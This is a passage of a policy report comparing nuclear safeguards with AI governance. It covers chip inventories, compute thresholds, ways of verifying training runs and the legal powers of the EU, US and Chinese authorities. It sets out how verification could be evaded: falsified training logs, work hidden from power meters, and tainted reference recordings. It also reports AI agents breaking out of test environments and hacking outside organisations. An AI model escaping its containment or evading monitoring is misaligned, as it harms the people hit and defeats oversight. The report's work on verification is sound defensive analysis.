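Companies have said different things in public and in private about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. The requirement that Nvidia announced later that month makes Foster's account more believable, but it does not show that the tool would work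 against a determined smuggler.

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026, but on 4 December it was not yet law. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on the move to add three export control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the prospects were good.

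Even if it passes, the act would cover only exported chips. A foreign government would learn nothing from it about the chips in Virginia or Texas, and the results would go to the U.S. government, not to an international agency. The act would work more like the IAEA's early safeguards on individual plants and fuel supplies than like a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

### What 1,000 missing chips could do

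Whether a missing chip matters depends on how much computing it can do. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity on average. A day has 86,400 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 = about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day

At that rate, the data centre would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

If 1% of the chips disappeared and worked at the same rate somewhere else, those 1,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^22 operations a day. They would take nearly eight years to reach 10^26 operations, but only about 290 days to reach 10^25. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer has additional duties.

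This comparison suggests roughly how often to count the chips. If someone stole them the day after an annual inventory, the thief could finish the run more than two months before the next inventory. With a count every three months, the thief could finish less than a third of the run before the loss was discovered. The IAEA reasons similarly when it considers how quickly a state could turn a material into bomb components.

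Small losses at several companies could also add up. If ten data centres of this size each lost 1% of their chips, a thief who collected all the missing chips would have 10,000, enough to perform 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in 290. Each company might regard its own loss as a minor inventory problem. Only someone who saw all ten sets of accounts would notice the pattern, which is a good reason to keep a single registry.

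These figures are optimistic for the thief. Keeping 1,000 chips working together takes fast connections, power, cooling and skilled staff, and a makeshift site might achieve much less than 40%.

### What would count as a significant quantity

For hardware, the equivalent of the 8 kg set for plutonium could be the number of chips needed to complete a training run of a given size within a given time. At the speed and rate of use assumed above, the numbers would be:

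| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 3,200 | About 800 |
| 10^26 operations | About 32,000 | About 7,900 |

The 1,000 missing chips would exceed the smallest of these quantities but be far below the others. An inspector therefore couldn't say whether the loss was significant until governments had agreed on both a threshold and a period.

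A US executive order of October 2023 set a precedent for a limit on capacity instead of on training runs. It included reporting requirements for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if they also had fast enough networking. The example data centre, at 100,000 × 10^15 operations a second, would be exactly at that limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A limit on capacity suits an inventory better than a limit on training runs, because an inspector can work out a building's capacity from the list of chips without knowing what the company did with them.

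Either kind of limit would soon be out of date. Physics determines how much plutonium can sustain a chain reaction, but nothing comparable fixes the number of operations that makes an AI model dangerous. If the next generation of chips is twice as fast, every number in the table falls by half. Better training algorithms also let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. They would make chips that went missing years ago more useful, whereas stolen plutonium does not become more useful over time.

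Other developments are reasons to raise the threshold. Ansari reports that the computing used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. At that rate, growth in computing would offset the tenfold increase in about 20 months. The EU can update its threshold, but the law contains no formula for doing so.

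Whether a government should raise or lower the threshold depends on its goal. If it mainly wants to monitor the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as training runs grow. If it wants to stop anyone from building a model that can do a particular harm, such as helping to make a pathogen, it should lower the threshold as algorithms improve. A treaty might need a separate threshold for each purpose.

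If the registry records the model and number of chips at each site, rather than just whether the site is above or below some limit, officials can recalculate every site's capacity whenever the limit changes. They would also need to specify the type of calculation, because the same chip performs more operations per second with less precise numbers.

### The comparison with uranium since 2024

In 2024 Sastry, Heim and colleagues compared compute with uranium in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Ansari restates the case for treating compute like uranium, which is that large training runs need physical sites with a lot of power, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and operations can be counted. The debate has since become more specific. Krawec notes that critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" because of general differences in technology and enforcement,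 and prefers to judge each tool separately. Ansari complains that policy writers have often assumed that hardware controls exist when nobody has built them, and that the controls most useful for a treaty are the least mature.

AI chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. They are separate items that can be counted, whereas nuclear material can be divided and can stick to the inside of pipes. The operator of a plutonium plant may be unable to notice the loss of several significant quantities, while a competent data centre operator could notice the loss of one server. Few companies make the chips, whereas many countries have uranium in the ground. Chips also lose much of their importance within years as faster ones replace them, but plutonium stays usable in weapons for far longer than any safeguards agreement is likely to last.

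Four other features of chips make the job harder.

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, a gap that a new American rule addresses. The chip stays in its rack, so an inventory would not reveal the rental. A plant's accounts would miss the enrichment of undeclared uranium in the same way. Ansari points out that cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. Officials could demand those records and require companies to check who their customers are. But a customer can split the work among several companies, each of which sees only part of it, and a company that uses its own chips has no rental records.

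A new registry would have no record of chips already sold unless manufacturers and buyers supplied one. The IAEA faces the same problem when a country with an established nuclear industry accepts safeguards. It starts from an initial report, which inspectors then check. Officials could similarly compare companies' declarations of their chips with manufacturers' sales records. Most chips already smuggled would be missing from the declarations, but the gap between sales and declarations would show roughly how many there were. New tracking hardware would take longer to help. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into the chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

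**Distributed training.** Inspectors can visit small nuclear facilities infrequently because a thief who took uranium from many of them would have to bring it together. AI developers, however, can increasingly train one model on networked chips in several places. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Twenty such groups would have as many chips as the data centre in the example. Exempting small sites would save much work, but an evader could then divide chips among sites small enough to be exempt.

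**Undeclared sites.** A secret data centre would not appear in any accounts, just as Iraq's secret nuclear programme did not, but its chips might. If the registry covers every maker, any chip in a secret building is either missing from another site or was never declared after its sale. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to relying on finding hidden buildings.

That method fails if a government controls a chip factory and doesn't report some of its output. Inspectors would have to monitor the factories too, which is practical only while there are few factories. Ansari warns that chip production is becoming less concentrated, and that there may be too many factories to monitor by the time the necessary hardware controls are developed.

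Inspectors could also look for the buildings, since AI data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.5 kilowatts, the full data centre in the example would need 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. The 1,000 missing chips would need only 1.5 megawatts. Smaller training runs are even harder to spot. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. Inspectors also could not tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling from electricity use alone. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms, so nobody knows how many innocent buildings inspectors would have to visit for every hidden data centre.

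## Checking training runs and models without taking company secrets

A chip inventory shows how much computing a company could do, but not what it used the chips for. A training run produces a set of weights, and nuclear accounting cannot detect the theft of weights.

### Why weights have no material balance

Suppose an AI developer has a model with a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An employee copies the file and takes the drive home. If the developer kept accounts like a fuel plant's, the year's balance would be:

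1 model at the start + 0 received − 0 shipped − 1 found at the end = 0 unaccounted for

Stealing a model by copying it leaves the original file in place, so more accurate measurement would not reveal the theft. Counting copies does not help much either, because a developer with many customers runs copies on many servers and adds and deletes them as demand changes. A thief also would not register the stolen copy. Nor can a company prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

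Companies could at least register a hash of each model, which is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the model's file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to check that the file is the registered model. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a thief could easily disguise a copy.

### What companies could declare instead

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose accounting for computing rather than files or electricity, because large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips for months, while files take up almost no space and electricity has too many other uses. Companies would confidentially declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they ran on them. A verifier would then have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules,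 that the same chips did nothing else, and that no other large cluster exists. Anyone trying to cheat would need to get past only the weakest of these checks.

Chip inventories address hidden clusters. For the rest, companies could make four declarations:

| Declaration | What a verifier could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The training run: code, data, starting weights and intermediate results | Whether re-running parts of it gives the same results | Whether the company ran something else as well |
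| The compute used, in chip-hours | Whether declared work explains all the time the chips had | Small hidden jobs |
| Custody of weights: where copies are and who can open them | Locks, access logs and data leaving the building | Copies that someone made before the checks began |
| Test results | Whether the registered model gives the same results again | Whether the tests measure the danger |

Unlike weights, compute can have a balance. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the company declares 50 million for training, 15 million for answering customers and 5 million when the chips were idle:

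72 − 50 − 15 − 5 = 2 million chip-hours unexplained

At the speed and rate of use assumed in the earlier inventory example, that is about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. Four such months would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

The sum is meaningful only if each declared calculation happened only once, at the time and place the company claims. A company could declare last year's training run again, or declare one run at two data centres, and secretly use the chips supposedly doing that work for something else. The proof-of-training schemes that Ansari reviews include a way to prevent double counting. Honest companies also repeat some calculations, for instance to avoid storing intermediate results, so a verifier has to know how much repetition the work needs.

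### Checking one run, step by step

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the chips process a batch of data and adjust the weights slightly. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built a check for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a language model, which means adapting it with further training. An inspector could follow the same procedure:

1. Before training, the company declares the starting model, the data and the settings, and hands over hashes of them.
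2. During training, it records a hash for every step. Every few steps it also saves the complete state of the run, including the weights, the random number generator and the position in the data.
3. At the end, it combines the hashes into one and gives that to the verifier. Any later change to the records would no longer match it.
4. Only then does a public source of random numbers determine which steps the verifier will check.
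5. For each of those steps, the verifier loads the last saved state before it, re-runs the training from there on trusted chips and compares the results.

The company has to commit to its records before it knows which ones will be checked, as some nuclear plants do with secure mailboxes.

In one test, Xia and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights for 100 steps and planted three violations. The verifier checked ten steps at random and caught one violation, a record that gave the size of an update as zero when the re-run gave about 0.085. The check took 145 seconds, and the training took 363.

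The chance of catching a false step depends on how many the company falsified. If 10 of 200 steps are false, checking 10 at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 5%. Sampling therefore suits a limit on computing better than a ban on particular data. A company has to falsify many steps to hide a large amount of work, but a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off.

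Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching cheating by concentrating on steps with unusual readings. This cut audit time by 49% in one case and 67% in another when the cheating involved altering a training setting. Audits took 38% longer when the cheating involved skipping updates, because those steps did not look unusual. The researchers also used their knowledge of the cheating to decide how many steps to check, which an inspector could not do.

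### When honest results differ

The verifier re-runs short stretches of training because a whole run has no single correct result. Two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points end with different, equally valid weights, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains. Re-running a few steps from a saved state, with the same data in the same order, should give nearly the same result each time.

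The remaining differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 4 in turn. But it calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and different chips add them in different orders. Over thousands of steps, these small differences can grow.

Xia and colleagues require results to match exactly, because a cheater could make many small changes within the tolerance if the verifier accepted results that were only close. In their tests on models with seven billion weights, the software settings and record-keeping needed for an exact match made training 13% to 50% slower. The verifier also needed the same type of chip and the same software as the company.

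Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at Gensyn, which makes software for reproducible calculations, removed the need for matching chips in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using a fixed order for every addition, so anyone can re-run any step of its training on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same numbers. Training was about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software, which a company in a commercial race would be unlikely to accept.

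The verifier may be able to take on that burden instead of the company. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, without changing how the chip works. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, but a full check would have to reproduce the others too. Ordinary processors are also far slower, so this would suit small samples.

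### Work hidden on the same chips

Re-running can confirm that the declared work took place but not that the chips did nothing else, so a verifier also needs a measure of their total activity. Electricity use seems a natural choice because every operation consumes energy.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a company could hide from a perfect power meter. On Nvidia's A100 chip, an operation in a common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. A company could do its declared work at the low end and let the verifier assume the high end. Hidden operations in a simpler format cost as little as 0.51 picojoules:

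(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = about 2.1 hidden operations for every declared one

Uncertainty about the chip's idle power leaves room for more. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work takes 42% of the chip's capacity and the simpler format runs twice as fast:

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The meter therefore could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format. A real cheater might not reach that upper limit, but a schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 41%. If the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions the researchers considered, the limit fell to 5.9%. At the 100,000-chip data centre, 5.9% of capacity would still be enough for 10^25 operations in about 20 days.

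The pattern of the current a chip draws reveals more about its work than the total does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted work. Software then raised an alarm whenever the current differed from that pattern. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

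The method fails if the company cheats while the verifier is making the reference recordings. Mixing 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of these recordings was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Someone would have to watch the chip while making the recordings and later test the monitor with disguised training. Kimpson compares an alarm from the monitor to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an explanation but does not prove a violation.

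Another method teaches software to recognise training directly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the software was 97% accurate on families of models it had not seen before. Its detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% against one form of disguised training, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98%.

Kimpson's perfect score is compatible with the weak limits on hidden computing because the limits allow for the best possible cheater, while the probe was tested against particular tricks by someone who did not adapt to it. The test also used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, so it is weak evidence of how well the probe would work on a cluster of 100,000 chips and against a government determined to evade detection.

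### Six layers and their readiness

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers. In principle, any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Partial versions exist | Researchers have often broken similar features, and hardware flaws are hard to repair |
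| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned equipment | Encrypted data is useless without the key |
| Analogue sensors and re-running | Meters track the chips' activity, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Needs new sensors and better analysis | Small jobs disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
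| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Could start soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use for other treaties | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Features inside the chips would show most clearly what the chips are doing, but could be the most expensive to fix. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

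The other three layers rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. But a government could staff a secret project with a few vetted people, and Baker and colleagues warn that companies will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

These ideas are not yet standard even among people who design AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, and only three include re-running declared work. But research is picking up. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights.

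Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually spare companies from handing over records. They let a company prove mathematically that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data. Ansari reports an earlier judgement that these proofs are too inefficient for large training runs, but Cankaya, a researcher on AI verification, has since admitted to underestimating how soon they could be practical. The proofs also have to establish the right thing. Kimpson and colleagues cite 2026 work showing that a "hollow" model can, with little computation, pass proofs meant to show that a real model is answering requests.

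### What an inspector could learn on site

An inspector walking through a data centre could count racks, identify chips and look for rooms missing from the plans. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the building's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. But the inspector could not tell by looking whether a rack was training a model or running one for customers.

Instruments reveal more, including things the company wants to hide. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. The traffic between chips is even more sensitive because it can include parts of the model and customers' data.

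This makes managed access harder than at Resende, where inspectors could see the pipes without seeing the bearings. In a data centre, the code, data and weights that need checking are also the company's secrets, so a human inspector could not see enough to check them without learning those secrets.

Baker and colleagues propose having computers check the company's files, in what they call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and guards the computers. The company controls the room around them, blocks wires and radio signals, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. The company's files go in, and only a short answer comes out, such as whether the re-run matched. The arrangement resembles the IAEA's practice of reading sensitive design documents on the premises.

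Short-notice visits, another nuclear practice, would work better for checking hardware than for checking training. With two hours' notice, a company would have little time to hide thousands of chips but plenty to stop a program and encrypt its files. Checks on training therefore need continuous records whose hashes the verifier already holds. Seals and cameras, also used in nuclear inspections, could protect both the chips and the verifier's meters, and most data centres already have cameras.

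*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous on-site checks and for re-running declared work. If these don't give enough assurance, the company must switch off its chips, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. A shutdown would be simple to verify but extremely expensive for the owner.

### Watching the exits

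An inventory of model weights cannot show whether someone has stolen a copy, so custody has to depend on who can access the files and what data leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a device on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the company kept the data. The verifier could later pick hashes at random, and the company would have to provide the matching data to a secure facility and show that its declared work accounted for it.

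If a two-terabyte model left disguised among 2,000 terabytes of ordinary traffic, about 0.1% of the records would be false. Checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.999^3,200 = 0.96

The device would also remove ways to hide a message, such as in the exact timing of data packets. The designers estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration version.

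The scheme resembles the cameras at a plutonium store more than the store's accounts, and it has similar limits. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a drive or installing a secret connection. The device would make it hard to send out the results of secret training, but it would not stop the training itself. The random checks also happen after the data has left, when the thief may already have made more copies.

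Finding a stolen copy of a model would be difficult because running it for a few users takes far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues doubt that power sensors or staff reports would reliably detect such small-scale use. Network taps or security features in the chips might detect it, but only on chips that have them.

### The conflict between evidence and secrecy

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the national security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology will settle these problems. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also be used to spy. The two sides did not agree on a full ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

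Daley argues that in AI, improving one part of verification can make another worse. For example, inspectors might install finer power sensors to catch small hidden jobs. Better software could later extract the design of a company's model from the sensors' recordings. The company would then want coarser sensors, which would miss small jobs. Opponents of the agreement would use that uncertainty to demand more inspections.

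A trusted cluster partly answers this, because a verifier who receives only "match" or "no match" learns very little about the model. But a "no match" may result from an honest mistake by the company, and inspectors would need details to find out. Baker and colleagues allow for giving auditors more information in such cases, so the risk to secrets would be greatest when the two sides already distrust each other. Daley's warning is harder to answer for power recordings, which hold far more information than a match result and can be analysed again years later.

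Another of Daley's doubts is political. In the essay's scenario, the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size, as a warning to each other and without limiting capability. A country that expected a lasting advantage from a secret lead would have little reason to join. No sensor can change that, although Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in verification now can influence which agreements become politically possible later. The 1963 treaty supports both views, because the two sides banned the tests they could detect from a distance but did not cover what they could not verify to each other's satisfaction.

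### What people on site could do now

Some checks need only access and trained staff. Inspectors could interview employees, read training logs on the company's own computers, seal racks and confirm that unused chips are switched off. If the company had kept the right records from the start, they could also re-run short stretches of training on commercial chips of the same type, as Xia and colleagues did. These checks would be reasonably good at catching a careless company, but much worse at catching a government that could tamper with the chips or forge the logs.

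Confidential tests of finished models are also feasible. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot used existing chip features that let two parties run an agreed calculation on their combined secret data. Baker and colleagues suspect that skilled hackers could break those features, so the method is better suited to cooperative companies than to hostile states. A contributor to the forum LessWrong suggests starting with checks on how companies use their models, and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

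Reliable checks against a hostile government would need equipment that nobody has yet deployed on a large scale. The most precise version could require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, and Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

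## Which authority could answer for AI companies, and on what terms

Inspectors can't use even perfect instruments if the company can turn them away. Checking chips or training runs therefore requires a government that can order the company to cooperate and is willing to share the results with other countries. A nuclear state authority can normally do both. No AI regulator is known to have all the same powers, though the European Commission has gained several of them since August 2026.

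| Power | Nuclear state authority | European Union | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Licence before the company takes possession of material | None before training; notice when a model passes the computing threshold | None | Security assessment and filing before some public services launch |
| Records | Ledgers for every material balance area | Technical documents about the model | A published safety framework | Details of the algorithm, filed with the regulator |
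| Reports | Every change in inventory | Serious incidents, and documents on request | Critical safety incidents | Explanations during an inspection |
| Access | Any facility | The model, including its code and weights | No general right of entry | Officials may inspect, and the company must cooperate |
| Penalties | Up to loss of the licence and prosecution | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Up to suspension of the service |
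| Data sent abroad | Required by the safeguards agreement | Allowed under confidentiality arrangements | No set procedure | Companies need official approval |

### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Only the AI Office, part of the Commission, can enforce these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers: the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission fines companies directly, much as it can punish nuclear companies under the Euratom Treaty.

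Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model only if the company's documents are insufficient or the office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. Nuclear inspectors need no such reason for routine inspections.

Once an evaluation starts, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, at every level that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot easily learn the tests. INFCIRC/153, by contrast, lets a state keep its most sensitive design documents at the plant. But Article 92 contains no express right to enter a building, so the Commission might be able to read a model's weights but not go into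 the data centre to count the chips.

The law is also a poor basis for continuous accounts. Under the act's confidentiality rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, officials may request only data strictly necessary for assessing a risk or using their powers, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. But nuclear accounts depend on routine reports and on figures from earlier years. A European chip registry would probably need its own law.

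The act applies to foreign companies. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* explains that foreign suppliers must appoint a representative in the EU. This gives the Commission leverage over American developers, but only as long as they want European customers.

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. The AI Office is also short-staffed. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

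The largest gaps in the EU's AI Act are its exclusions. According to the European Commission, the act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release, or systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government has to describe a nuclear plant to the IAEA before construction starts, but lawyers disagree about how far an AI developer's duties apply before it releases a model.

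In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

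Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the EU could make promises to other countries about models on sale but not about the newer ones still in the laboratory.

### Who could sign for American and Chinese developers

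For about 15 months, the US government collected some of the information about AI companies that an authority modelled on a nuclear one would want. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report planned training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports on large data centres, the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) adds that the order required cloud companies to identify their customers. The reports to the government could have served as the initial declaration for a national system.

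President Trump's revocation of the order shows that an executive order is a weak basis for a promise to other governments. The American nuclear agreements, by contrast, had the backing of Congress.

State laws now fill part of the gap. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. European law does not clearly require such summaries.

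New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires companies to obtain a licence, list their chips or admit inspectors.

The US Constitution also forbids individual states to make treaties. California can collect information from many of the leading developers, but it cannot promise Japan anything about them. The federal government can make that promise, but Congress would have to pass a law to give it the same power over AI developers that it has over nuclear companies. The state laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

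China's government has more direct control. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before launching a public service that could influence public opinion. Officials may inspect the company, which has to explain its training data and algorithms. The rules exclude research and services that are not open to the public in China, and they deal more with a model's output than with the number of chips used to train it.

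The Chinese government could probably open a data centre to inspectors faster than the American government, but it would find it harder to convince other countries that it had opened all of them. The state controls the evidence as well as the companies, because a separate law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

The EU is the only one of the three with an explicit rule for sending companies' confidential information to foreign regulators. Article 78 allows this if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees confidentiality. But the article refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries", so the EU might need new wording before it could report to an international agency. The EU would also need its member states' agreement to make any promise about military AI, because national security remains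 their responsibility.

### One model in three countries

Suppose a company in California trains a model on rented chips in Japan and sells access to users in Germany. If the company were shipping uranium from Japan to Germany, responsibility for it would pass from the Japanese government to the German one. But if it copies the model's weights to a server in Frankfurt, the German government becomes responsible for the copy while the Japanese government remains responsible for the original.

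The wording of INFCIRC/153 covers both territory and jurisdiction, so it would not settle which government answers for a training run that an American company carries out on chips in Japan. Japan would be responsible because the chips are there, and the United States because the company is American. Having two responsible governments is safer than having none, but each might assume that the other was checking.

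Governments could sensibly divide the work by what each can check. Japan could answer for the chips and the hours each customer rented. The United States could answer for the training run and the custody of the weights, because the managers and most of the records are there. The EU could answer for the terms on which the company sells the model in Germany.

Japan and the United States could then compare their figures, as the IAEA compares a shipper's report with a receiver's. If the data centre reports that the customer used 50 million chip-hours in a month and the developer declares 45 million:

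50 − 45 = 5 million chip-hours unexplained

At the speed and rate of use assumed in the earlier examples, that is about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, nearly three quarters of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Neither government would have noticed the difference in its own accounts.

Someone also has to add up the computing that a developer does in different countries. If the developer used 6 × 10^24 operations in Japan and the same number in Canada to train one model, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25. That is above the EU's threshold, but each host country would see only half of it. The American authority would need the developer's worldwide figures, and the host countries would have to send their own figures so that it could check the developer's.

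This division does not work for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. No receiving government takes over responsibility, because the model has no single destination. The developer's government could answer for the decision to publish, but hardly for what happens to the copies.

### Certifying governments or inspecting companies

Most proposals for an international AI agency put governments between the agency and the companies, but they differ over how much the agency should check the companies itself. In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify jurisdictions by judging whether their rules and enforcement met an international standard. Each country would supervise its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. One model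 for this is the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' defences against money laundering.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that could also monitor companies and data centres itself. Governments would first require developers to notify them of large training runs, and data centres would later submit usage reports. The agency would help make national rules consistent, then check whether companies had published what they had promised, and only later try inspections. Like the IAEA, it would also help spread the technology's benefits, for instance by supporting countries in gaining skills and computing infrastructure.

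Certification would be easier to start because it would require less access to companies' secrets. But it would leave out half of the nuclear arrangement, so it could miss false chip accounts in a country with excellent laws. A certificate would also rest mainly on information from the party under review, which Kratzer warned against in 1971. Belfield describes the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and an agency could reasonably begin with certification if governments agreed in advance to add measurements later.

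Belfield also proposes controlling access to chips to make up for the lack of AI licences. A government could bar a company from building up a large stock of advanced chips unless the company accepted oversight. Internationally, a "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop chip exports to countries without an approved system. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods in Belfield's comparison has six to 59 manufacturers.

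This would affect future purchases more than chips a company already owns, and would have little effect on a country that could make its own chips. Belfield also accepts that these proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training made large concentrations of chips less important.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

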